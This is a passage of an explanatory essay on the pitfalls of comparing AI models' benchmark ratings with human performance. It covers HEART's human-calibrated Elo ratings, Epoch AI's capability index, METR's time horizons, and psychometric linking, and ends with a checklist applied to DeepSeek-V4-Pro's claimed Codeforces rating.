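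These ratings are human-calibrated because the same comparisons included both people's and models' replies. GPT-5's 102-point lead over "Best Human" would ordinarily mean an expected score of 64%.

HEART's ratings don't have quite that meaning, because the researchers weighted each win from 1 to 5 according to how strongly the judge preferred the reply. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with a weight of 1 each, and B wins the other 40 with a weight of 3 each, B has 120 weighted wins to A's 60. B is then rated 120 points higher, although A won more often.

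#### What "Best Human" stands for

The "Best Human" entry combines the highest-scoring of the three human replies to each chat, so it doesn't represent a single person. The paper's methods section calls the same selection "Average Human". Each model wrote only one reply per chat, so the comparison gives people the same kind of advantage that a company gains on Chatbot Arena by testing several variants and publishing the best.

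The size of the advantage depends on how much the replies within a chat varied in quality. If the standard deviation was 100 points, the best of three replies would on average be 85 points above a typical one. A typical human reply would then be rated about 1425, below 14 of the 16 models instead of below 8.

The single "Best Human" entry can also hide large differences between writers. Suppose that, rated separately, two of the 12 would get 1650 and the other ten 1480. Their average would be 1508, close to the published figure. GPT-5 would be rated above ten of the writers and below two, but the leaderboard would show only that it was about 100 points above "Best Human".

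HEART's other human entry shows how much the choice of people matters. It consists of the original replies, written by people with brief training in supportive conversation, and it finished last. All 16 models beat it, but only 8 beat "Best Human". The two human entries are 167 points apart, which is more than the gap between "Best Human" and GPT-5. Some of that difference may be because "Best Human" was the best of three replies, and some may be because the original supporters were writing in a live chat.

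#### How far AI judges agreed with people

HEART also had models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families judge the replies. Across 1,125 comparisons, AI judges agreed with people 78.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 79.5% of the time. Where the five human judges had no clear consensus, agreement between AI and people fell to 61.3%. When AI judges disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm but generic replies.

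The nearly equal percentages may overstate how well the AI judges perform. The methods section defines their agreement with people as a match between the AI judges' majority and the human majority, and a majority is more reliable than one person. If any two people agree 79.5% of the time and all pairs of replies are equally hard to judge, each person agrees with the underlying consensus about 88% of the time, and a majority of five does so about 99% of the time. A very good AI judge should then match the majority in far more than 78.7% of comparisons. This is only a rough estimate, because some pairs are much harder to judge than others.

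The AI judges agreed with each other more often, in 85.9% of comparisons on average. They probably share some preferences that people don't, so adding more AI judges would not remove all their errors.

How far models appear to be ahead of people also depends on who judges. HEART bases its ratings on human judges' comparisons, but also lists win rates from AI judges. GPT-5's rating predicts that it would win about 66% of comparisons against the rest of the field. Under AI judges, it won 85.9% and "Best Human" won 53.0%. Converted to Elo points, the AI judges' win rates would put GPT-5 nearly 300 points ahead of people, compared with 102 in the human-judged ratings. When people compared human replies with models' replies, they preferred the model's in 46.8% of cases and the human's in 35.8%, and called the rest ties.

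### HEART's standard errors are too small

HEART's methods section gives the standard error of a rating, before conversion to Elo points, as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons that include the entry. The formula ignores who the opponents were and how one-sided the results were. In the formula used for o3's chess rating, a game adds at most 0.25 to the sum under the square root, whereas HEART's formula is equivalent to adding 1 for every comparison. Even if every comparison were between equals, the standard error would be about

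$$SE \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so HEART's intervals are at most about half as wide as they should be.

Correcting HEART's formula could change whether GPT-5's 7.8-point lead over Polaris 4.0, the second-ranked entry, is statistically significant. If the 42,000 comparisons were spread evenly over the 18 entries, each entry would have about 4,667. HEART's formula would then give each rating a standard error of 2.5 Elo points and the difference between two ratings a margin of error of about 7 points, so the lead would look significant. With the corrected formula, the margin is about 14 points and the lead could easily be chance.

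Repeated judgments make the true uncertainty even larger. Five people judged each pair of replies, and each model wrote only one reply per chat, so an unusually good reply affects many comparisons. If each of the 300 chats counted only once, each rating would be uncertain by about ±39 points. For some analyses, HEART's paper also describes a bootstrap that resamples whole conversations, which accounts for this repetition much better. It doesn't account for the choice of the 12 writers, though, and a different 12 might have had very different ratings.

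### Choosing which people to compare with

The meaning of "human level" depends on which people do the work. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied to write GDPval tasks, so the benchmark's human entries probably come from above-average workers. Suppose a model scores 48% against these experts, and a typical worker in the same job would score 30% against them. Under the Elo formula, the model's expected score against the typical worker would be 68%, so a report could accurately describe the model as either just below human level or clearly above it.

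The comparisons depend on working conditions as well as skill. GDPval's professionals spent about seven hours on an average task, by their own estimates, while GPT-5 took minutes. HEART's 12 writers wrote an average of 75 replies each, in conversations they had not taken part in. HEART's results apply to short written messages from strangers. A clinician who knows the patient, can ask questions and can write more than 40 words may do much better, and so might a writer who is paid more or has longer to think.

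HEART's ban on AI keeps model-written text out of the human replies, but many professionals now use AI in their daily work. For an employer, the relevant comparison may be between a professional using a model and the model alone. GDPval's main results don't cover professionals using models. Patwardhan and colleagues only estimate how fast they would work. A professional who tried GPT-5 once, checked the result and redid any unsatisfactory work would, by their estimate, finish about 1.12 times as fast as one working without a model.

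Evaluators could learn more from the human results by rating each person separately. HEART already has the replies needed to do this. With 75 chats per writer, each rating would have an uncertainty of roughly ±80 points if every chat counted once. That is too imprecise to rank all 12 writers, but precise enough to show whether a few of them were far better than GPT-5.

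## Benchmark scales without and with human working times

GDPval and HEART needed judges to compare people's work with models'. Two widely used scales mostly do without judges and score models against tasks instead of opponents. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number and uses no data about people. The time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, depends on how long skilled people need for each task. The two scales use nearly the same mathematics, but only METR's supports statements about people.

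### Item response models

Both scales draw on *item response theory*, a family of statistical models for tests. The simplest, the Rasch model, predicts the chance of success from only the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Others also give each question a slope, which sets how sharply that chance rises with ability.

In theory, someone's estimated ability should be the same whichever questions they answer. According to Stata's glossary of item response theory, this holds only if the statistical model fits the data exactly. Neither Epoch AI's data nor METR's fit exactly, so a language model's score on either scale depends partly on the choice of tasks.

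### How Epoch AI calculates its index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They work with a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its answers to single questions:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, like a chess player against an equal. The fitted values are those that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

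Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The scores of models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, which is a form of linking. By June 2026, Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. As with Elo ratings, adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change any prediction. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes doesn't either. Elo ratings can't be rescaled this way, because a 400-point lead always means ten-to-one odds.

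Ho and colleagues settled both choices by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at high effort is at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, a scale it calls arbitrary.

Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test because both summarise performance on many kinds of task. But an IQ of 130 describes someone's position among people who took the test, while an index score of 130 means that a model is level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

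#### How a score moves without a new test

Epoch AI estimates all model scores and benchmark difficulties together, so new data can shift a model's score even when its own results haven't changed. New benchmarks are a likely source of these shifts because most models score near zero on them at first, and Ho and colleagues think the fit then tends to overestimate their difficulty. As stronger models take a benchmark, its estimated difficulty can fall, and a good result on it then raises a model's score less.

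The way benchmarks are divided also affects the scale. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered them separately, that benchmark would have about twice the influence, even with no new answers collected.

The subjects that the benchmarks cover also affect how the models rank. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Adding coding benchmarks would therefore tend to raise Claude models' scores, and adding image benchmarks would tend to lower them. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, which limits the effect of any single benchmark.

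#### An invented example on Epoch AI's scale

Suppose model M has a capability of 2.0 and model N has 2.25, on the scale where WinoGrande is at 0.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | M's predicted score | N's predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law questions | 1.5 | 2 | 73% | 82% |
| Physics problems | 2.25 | 4 | 27% | 50% |

N's lead of 0.25 corresponds to 9 percentage points in law and 23 in physics, whereas a given Elo lead always predicts the same expected score. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no current measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of ability.

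These figures support the claim that N is more capable than M on benchmarks like these, but not any claim about people, because the fit included no human scores.

Suppose a group of graduates takes both tests and scores 73% in law and 90% in physics. The law result would put them at 2.0, level with M, and the physics result would put them at 2.8, well above N. No single number reproduces both results. Testing people on more benchmarks would give them an average position, but that average would depend heavily on which benchmarks they took, since people and models find different things hard.

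Ranking first on the index doesn't show that a model can do a person's job either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used human working time as the measure of difficulty. If skilled people need time $t$ for a task, a model's chance of success is

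$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fit estimates only $h$ and $\beta$ for each model and keeps the human times fixed, so every task acts as an anchor.

The zero point and unit therefore come from human working time. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long and would overstate how long the tasks take people. Doubling all the numbers on Epoch AI's scale would only be a harmless change of convention.

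#### Timing people and filling the gaps

The first study used about 170 tasks. One of the shortest, which takes people about three seconds, is to pick out a shell script (a file of commands) from four file names. One of the longest, which takes eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

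Some tasks have no usable human time because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded, so a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. The first study had 21 such tasks out of 169. METR later enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% lack valid human times.

METR (2026) checked how accurate these estimates were, using tasks for which it also had measured times. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could easily take two hours or more than a day. A single person's measured time is also noisy, with 80% of attempts within a factor of three.

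*BRIDGE (2026)* proposes a cheaper way to estimate human times for tasks that people haven't been timed on. It estimates each task's difficulty from models' results, much as Epoch AI does for benchmarks, and uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into time. The conversion still requires human times for some tasks, and it becomes a guess for tasks longer than any that people have done.

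Ho and colleagues linked the two scales through models that had a score on both:

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} \approx e^{\,3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

The formula gives 181 minutes for GPT-5. METR estimated 138 minutes with its original tasks and 214 with the enlarged set. The formula works reasonably well for models of that period, but all its information about people comes from METR's timings.

#### An invented example on METR's scale

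Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and $\beta = 1$. Its odds of success are then $h/t$, so it succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

From this result, we can say that the model succeeds about half the time on self-contained software tasks that take skilled contractors about four hours, but not whether it is as good as a contractor or worse. The four-hour figure is based only on contractors who succeeded, and many didn't. In the first study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at tasks lasting a minute or more. A model that succeeds half the time might therefore be close to the people METR hired, although METR says that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

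### A 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest report, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. In the first study, o3's horizon was about 110 minutes, and the doubling time since 2019 was about seven months.

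METR needed new tasks to measure such long horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the previous task collection, which had no task longer than 30 hours.

The doubling time is more reliable than the 27-hour figure. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, all the horizons would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

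An error that grows with task length would also affect the doubling time, and the longest tasks are the ones that people have done least often. Horizons and doubling times also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, the horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

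Equal multiples of time don't always represent equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why a 27-hour horizon doesn't cover every 27-hour job

The 27-hour horizon is for a 50% success rate, and horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. At the same ratio, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks shorter than three hours.

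Running the model again may not help when it fails. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. A 27-hour job in an office may depend on last month's conversations, a client who changes the requirements, and colleagues who must approve each step. Other jobs are long only because they contain many short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a model with a short time horizon could complete weeks of such work.

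The horizon also applies mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a January 2026 post about the method's limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on reading a screen. If that ratio still held, a 27-hour horizon for software would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes for such tasks. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

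Models do worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's latest evaluation, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with data on how OpenAI and Google use models internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios suggest that horizons based on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of ordinary research tasks that a model can complete reliably. They can't be used to correct METR's figure of 27 hours, because METR measured it at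 50% success.

### Objections to METR's human times

#### The people METR timed

METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The best engineers would be faster, so a model's horizon would be shorter if METR timed them instead. METR agrees, and says that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than 25%. It considers consistency more important than which convention is chosen.

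The treatment of failed attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up after ten hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than ten hours, but METR leaves out failed attempts because, it says, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler found that including them would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

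#### Familiarity with the code

People work much faster on code they know. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

If the same ratio applied to longer tasks, 27 hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. METR replies that its task lengths describe someone new to a project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. This clarifies what the horizon means, but a company deciding whether a model can replace its experienced staff would still need to time those staff.

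#### The small number of long tasks

In the January collection, 31 of the 228 tasks had a listed length of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. *How to game the METR plot* similarly argues that about 14 of the original tasks largely determined the horizons of leading models in 2025, and that a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on cybersecurity contests.

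A few tasks can change a model's horizon by hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because they included a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

METR accepts that it has too few long tasks and points to its wide confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval around the first estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for errors in the human times. METR thinks it has probably overestimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks, because overestimating a task's length can put it among the longest. By one rough calculation, correcting for this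 would shorten the horizons of the leading models of early 2026 by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

The November update added tasks that, according to Newsroom America, are estimated to take people far longer. These tasks extend the scale's range, but estimated times don't link the scale to human performance the way measured times do.

#### The choice of 50% success

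Many employers need far more than 50% reliability. METR agrees that some tasks require at least 98% success before they are worth automating, but notes that horizons at 80% success have doubled at nearly the same rate as those at 50%. In the first study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them broken, because 99% success would be impossible if 2% of the tasks were broken.

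Tasks that a model completes about half the time also provide the most information about its horizon, just as games between equals do for a chess rating. But results on very easy tasks can still change the estimate. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better record made the fitted curve steeper and it reached 50% at a shorter task length. METR found that giving all models the same slope predicted held-out results better, and Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length.

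The 80% horizon is even more sensitive to the method. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR's own alternative curves mostly raise the 80% horizon, and some of them double it for recent models.

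## What to check before comparing a model's rating with a human's

A model and a person can both have a rating of 1500 and still differ greatly in strength. Eight checks catch most of the ways this can happen. The early checks require only a leaderboard's methods page, but the last requires new games against people. Doing them in order saves work, because comparing ratings from two different tasks is meaningless no matter how many games each rating is based on.

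### 1. Compare the tasks and rules

Anyone comparing two ratings should write down, for each one, what counts as a game, what the player can see, how a game ends and who decides the winner. Any difference that could change a result is a reason to doubt the comparison. Chatbot Arena scores can't be compared with chess ratings, for example, because voters' preferences, not the rules of a game, decide the result of each Arena battle.

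Other mismatches are harder to spot. On the Lichess-based leaderboard that put o3 at 1334, a model loses if it tries two illegal moves in the same position. Lichess's board doesn't accept illegal moves, so people never lose this way there. A weak model's rating therefore partly measures its ability to choose legal moves, which people's Lichess ratings don't measure.

Small differences in method can also add up. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a review of attempts to connect American school tests, describes a national reading assessment whose 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds after several changes in method. Later studies found very small effects, none of which could have caused the drop alone, but together they made a substantial difference.

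### 2. Find out who is in the field

One check is whether any people have ratings of their own. Chatbot Arena fails because people only vote in it, and the current GDPval-AA fails because its comparisons include no professional's work. If people are rated, it also matters who they are and how many there are. HEART's "Best Human", for example, represents the best of three replies from a group of 12 writers.

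If models and people often play each other under the same rules, a single statistical fit can rate them all. Otherwise, the comparison depends on a link between the two groups' ratings. Models and people may rarely meet even on the same site. DeepMind's chess network played almost entirely against other bots on Lichess until the researchers made it decline those games.

### How linking works

Exam boards often need to compare scores from different tests, so educational testers have worked on this problem, called linking, for about a century. The simplest method is to give both tests to the same students. Another is to divide students at random and give each half one test. A third uses an anchor test, C. One group takes tests A and C, another takes B and C, and the scores on C connect A to B.

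All three have counterparts in ratings, but only two are usable here. A model that plays both other models and people is like a student who takes both tests. A chess engine that plays language models in one place and people in another serves the same purpose as test C. The third, random division, is impossible because nobody can randomly assign players to be people or models.

Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a standard reference on the subject, lists six requirements for the strongest kind of link, called equating, which makes two scores interchangeable:

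- The tests measure the same thing.
- Students take them under the same conditions.
- Both tests are highly and equally reliable.
- A student of any ability has no reason to prefer one test to the other.
- The conversion is the same for every group of students.
- Converting a score there and back returns the original score.

Even two versions of the same exam rarely meet all six conditions perfectly. A link between models' ratings and people's ratings usually falls well short of them, so the converted rating is an estimate that may depend on which models were used to make the link.

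Using an anchor also assumes that its relationship to each scale, measured in one group of players, holds for the other group. For example, an engine level that earned a rating of 750 against people must also play like a 750 against language models. Komodo Dragon's levels didn't meet this condition with o3. Moses advises that an anchor test should resemble the tests it connects, but a program that moves at random resembles neither people nor language models.

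#### Common questions instead of common players

Human and model ratings can also be linked by giving people and models the same questions. The link works if every question is easier for models by the same amount, because a difference in ability alone can explain that. It fails if some questions are much easier for models than for people and others are harder.

Attempts to use language models as stand-ins for students provide some evidence of this. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the order of difficulty that people experience, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. In one example, difficulties estimated from models typically differed from the human values by 1.90 units, even though the questions' difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. Part of that error could be a shift of all the questions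 together, which is harmless, unlike a change in their order.

*Position* (2025), a paper arguing against the use of human tests on AI, recommends checking whether equal scores show equal ability in people and language models before comparing them. Researchers fit the same statistical model to each group's answers, then compare the estimated parameters. If the parameters differ significantly, equal scores don't show equal ability. With few people or few language models, finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that the scores are comparable.

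### 3. Trace each anchor's rating to its source

Each anchor's rating should be based on results against human opponents. An anchor fails this check if somebody chose its rating or took it from a list of engines that mostly play each other. For example, the random mover on the Lichess-based leaderboard has a chosen rating, and Kaggle's estimate for o3 depends on CCRL's engine list.

The date of a link also matters, because an accurate link can become inaccurate over time. The National Research Council cites Kentucky and North Carolina, where scores on the states' own tests rose somewhat more than scores on the national assessment. As teaching moved closer to a state's test, that test became easier for each new group of students, and an earlier link would have overestimated their national results. Similarly, if companies train models for a particular leaderboard, a link made with last year's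 models could overrate this year's.

### 4. Count the results that join models to people

Thousands of games among models and among humans don't make their ratings comparable if only a few games connect the two groups. It helps to count the connecting games and give little weight to lopsided ones, as the standard-error formula for o3's chess rating does.

The number of linking players matters as well as the number of games. GPT-4o and GPT-5, the two models that link GDPval to GDPval-AA, implied very different ratings for professionals, a problem that would have gone unnoticed with only one model. Two models are still too few to test a straight-line fit, because a line passes through any two points exactly, whatever their errors. Detecting a bad fit takes at least three linking models, and several more are better.

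### 5. See whether the anchors reach the model's level

Suppose three models have ratings both in a field of models and on a human scale, and a fourth has only a field rating.

| Model | Field rating | Measured human-scale rating | Estimate from average offset | Estimate from fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 900 | 800 | 900 |
| B | 1200 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| C | 1400 | 1100 | 1200 | 1100 |
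| D | 1600 | none | 1400 | 1200 |

The human-scale ratings are 100, 200 and 300 points lower than the field ratings, or 200 on average. Subtracting 200 from D's field rating gives an estimated human-scale rating of 1400. This method assumes that a point represents the same difference in skill on both scales, and its estimates for A and C are each off by 100 points.

The linear method that Moses describes matches the spread of the two sets of ratings as well as their averages:

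$$\text{human-scale rating} = \mu_H + \frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_F}\,(x - \mu_F)$$

$x$ is the field rating, $\mu_F$ and $\mu_H$ are the linking models' average ratings on the field and human scales, and $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_H$ are the standard deviations of those ratings. For D, the formula gives 1000 + (100/200) × (1600 − 1200) = 1200. The slope is one half, so a 200-point lead among models corresponds to a 100-point lead against people.

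The line is the better choice, but both estimates are extrapolations, because no model above 1400 has a measured human-scale rating. The three points show that the line fits between 1000 and 1400, but the relationship may bend beyond that, as the conversion from Lichess to FIDE ratings does. Against a person rated 1300, D's expected score would be 64% under the 1400 estimate and 36% under the 1200 estimate.

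The line's estimates also have more sampling error outside the range. If each human-scale rating has a standard error of 50 points, the estimate has a margin of about 57 points either way at a field rating of 1200 and about 150 at 1600. These margins assume that the relationship stays linear. With standard errors of 100 points, the three models' ratings wouldn't be enough to rule out a constant offset.

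On a real leaderboard, this check involves comparing the model's level with the highest and lowest anchors. The early estimate for Claude Opus 4 was probably far below Kaggle's weakest engine, and the top chess engines are far above the best human players. School tests suggest that links may fail well before the ends of the range. In one study that the National Research Council summarises, a link predicted states' average scores but was inaccurate at the top and bottom, with an error of about 0.3 standard deviations among low scores.

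#### Testing the link on different groups

A link should also give the same answer whichever models supply it. Split the linking models into groups, such as those that reason at length before answering and those that don't, and calculate the conversion for each. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced two measures of how far such conversions differ. One of them applies to a single score $x$:

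$$\text{RMSD}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_g w_g\,\big(e_g(x) - e(x)\big)^2}}{\sigma_H}$$

In this formula, $e(x)$ is the conversion from all the linking models, $e_g(x)$ is the conversion from group $g$ alone, and $w_g$ is that group's share of the models. Suppose a field rating of 1400 converts to 1160 using the reasoning models, 1040 using an equal number of others, and 1100 using all of them. The typical difference between a group's conversion and the overall one is 60 points, or 0.6 standard deviations if $\sigma_H$ is 100.

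That would be a serious failure by the standards of school testing. When researchers linked North Carolina's test to the national assessment, they had to adjust the results by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. The National Research Council treats this as evidence that the link was unsuitable for predicting individual students' scores, although it worked for the state as a whole. For ratings, the difference is easier to interpret in points than in units of $\sigma_H$, because $\sigma_H$ depends on which models are on the list.

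Passing with one split doesn't guarantee passing with another. The Anchor Test Study of the 1970s, which used about 200,000 students to set norms and linked eight reading tests, found reasonably similar relationships for boys and girls but not for different racial groups. (The tests had also changed so much that the study was obsolete by the time it came out, a risk that anyone linking language models will recognise.)

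For language models, the most important split is between models and people. It is also the hardest to test, because both must have faced the same engines or questions under the same conditions.

### 6. Match time, tools and attempts

It helps to list the time each side had, the tools it could use, how many attempts it made and who chose the best one, and then to look for results under equal limits. Without such results, a rating may describe conditions that no person had. Allowing o4-mini ten attempts instead of one raised its estimated Codeforces rating by more than 500 points.

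The procedure used to run a model can determine whether it reaches a human standard. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, tested a small model on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. After training for such contests, the model scored 291 points. Adding a procedure that repeatedly wrote, tested and revised programs raised its score to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

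The same work shows how to match conditions more closely. During the 2026 Olympiad, a larger system worked under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. These scores can be compared directly, without a rating or link, because they come from the same problems. However, the limits applied to what the system submitted, and it could draft and test programs in parallel on a large cluster of computers, which a contestant can't do.

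### 7. Find out what the interval covers

It helps to check what the researchers repeated to calculate the interval. If they only resampled existing results, the interval leaves out the variation that would come from new model answers, other settings and other contests. The educational literature has the same weakness. Moses notes that standard errors for a link between test scores usually treat the tests and their questions as fixed and allow only the sample of students to vary.

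MiniMax-M2's average ratings differed by up to 349 points across three runs on the same Codeforces contests, so its rating was clearly not repeatable. By the usual formula for a sample of three, the mean of those runs is uncertain by nearly 490 points either way. Three runs can therefore reveal a problem, but they are too few to measure a rating precisely. Zheng and colleagues recommend fixing the submission order and the choice of contests, looking for other influences on the result, and running each model several times.

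Changes of setting need separate ratings. An average over Gemini 3 Pro's very different chess ratings at high and medium effort would describe neither.

### 8. Predict new results against people

The last and most convincing check is to write down the model's expected score against people with established ratings before they play it. For model D, 50 games against people rated 1300 would be enough, because the expected score is 18 points using the fitted line and 32 using the average offset, while chance would move the total by about 7 points either way.

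A link can pass this kind of test. The National Research Council describes one between the American national assessment and an international study of mathematics and science. The researchers made the link without Minnesota, which had taken part in both. The shares of Minnesota's 13- and 14-year-olds in the top 10% and top half internationally were within 2 to 5 percent of the link's predictions.

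The MicroMax developer based a claim about human players on the chess app's CCRL rating, and the evidence against the claim came from users' complaints. A planned series of games against people would have been better evidence than either.

### The checks applied to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 3206

*DeepSeek-V4* claims that V4-Pro, at maximum effort, has a Codeforces rating of 3206 and ranks 23rd among human competitors on the site's leaderboard. The news site ForkLog reported this as 23rd place among the world's active programmers, a much larger group than the people who enter Codeforces contests. The claim is worth examining because DeepSeek explains its method in unusual detail.

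| Check | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task and rules | Mostly passes | Real contest problems and Codeforces-style scoring, but tests written by DeepSeek's experts |
| Field | Passes | Rated people competed in all 14 contests |
| Source of anchors' ratings | Passes, with a doubt | Contestants earned their ratings against each other, though some may have used AI |
| Results joining models to people | Passes for a rough estimate | 114 problems, but only 14 contests |
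| Range of anchors | Doubtful | Very few people have ratings near or above 3206 |
| Time, tools and attempts | Fails in part | Typical human solving times stand in for the model's own, and it has up to ten attempts |
| Interval | Fails | DeepSeek gives 3206 as a single number |
| New results against people | Not tested | The contests were already over |

The missing confidence interval matters most for the claim of 23rd place. DeepSeek's average alone doesn't show how much the model's rating varied between contests. If the standard deviation was 200 points, the average over 14 contests would be uncertain by about 105 points either way. Near the top of the standings, a difference of one place in a single contest can change the rating for that contest by more than 105 points.

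The table also doesn't show whether the model had seen the contest problems during training. The contests ran from May to November 2025, and DeepSeek published the model in 2026. In its account of the Codeforces method, *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't specify whether the training data ended before the contests. The model may therefore have seen published solutions to problems that the human contestants were solving for the first time. OpenAI avoided this problem with o3 by choosing contests held after that model's training cut-off.

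DeepSeek's results support the more limited claim that, with typical human solving times and up to ten attempts per problem, V4-Pro's programs would have placed it among the strongest contestants in Division 1. The results don't show whether it would have ranked 23rd, 10th or 60th.

New contests could test the rating directly. A player rated 3206 should finish ahead of a given contestant rated 3000 about 77% of the time, and ahead of one rated 2800 about 91% of the time. DeepSeek could enter a fixed version of the model in the next ten Division 1 contests, timed live, and compare how often it finishes ahead of contestants at each rating with those predictions.

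### What a leaderboard needs to publish

Readers can run most of the checks themselves if the operators of a leaderboard publish six things:

- the task and scoring rules, including what happens after an illegal move, a timeout or a tie
- which rated players are people, how many there are and how the operators chose them
- where each anchor's rating came from, and when
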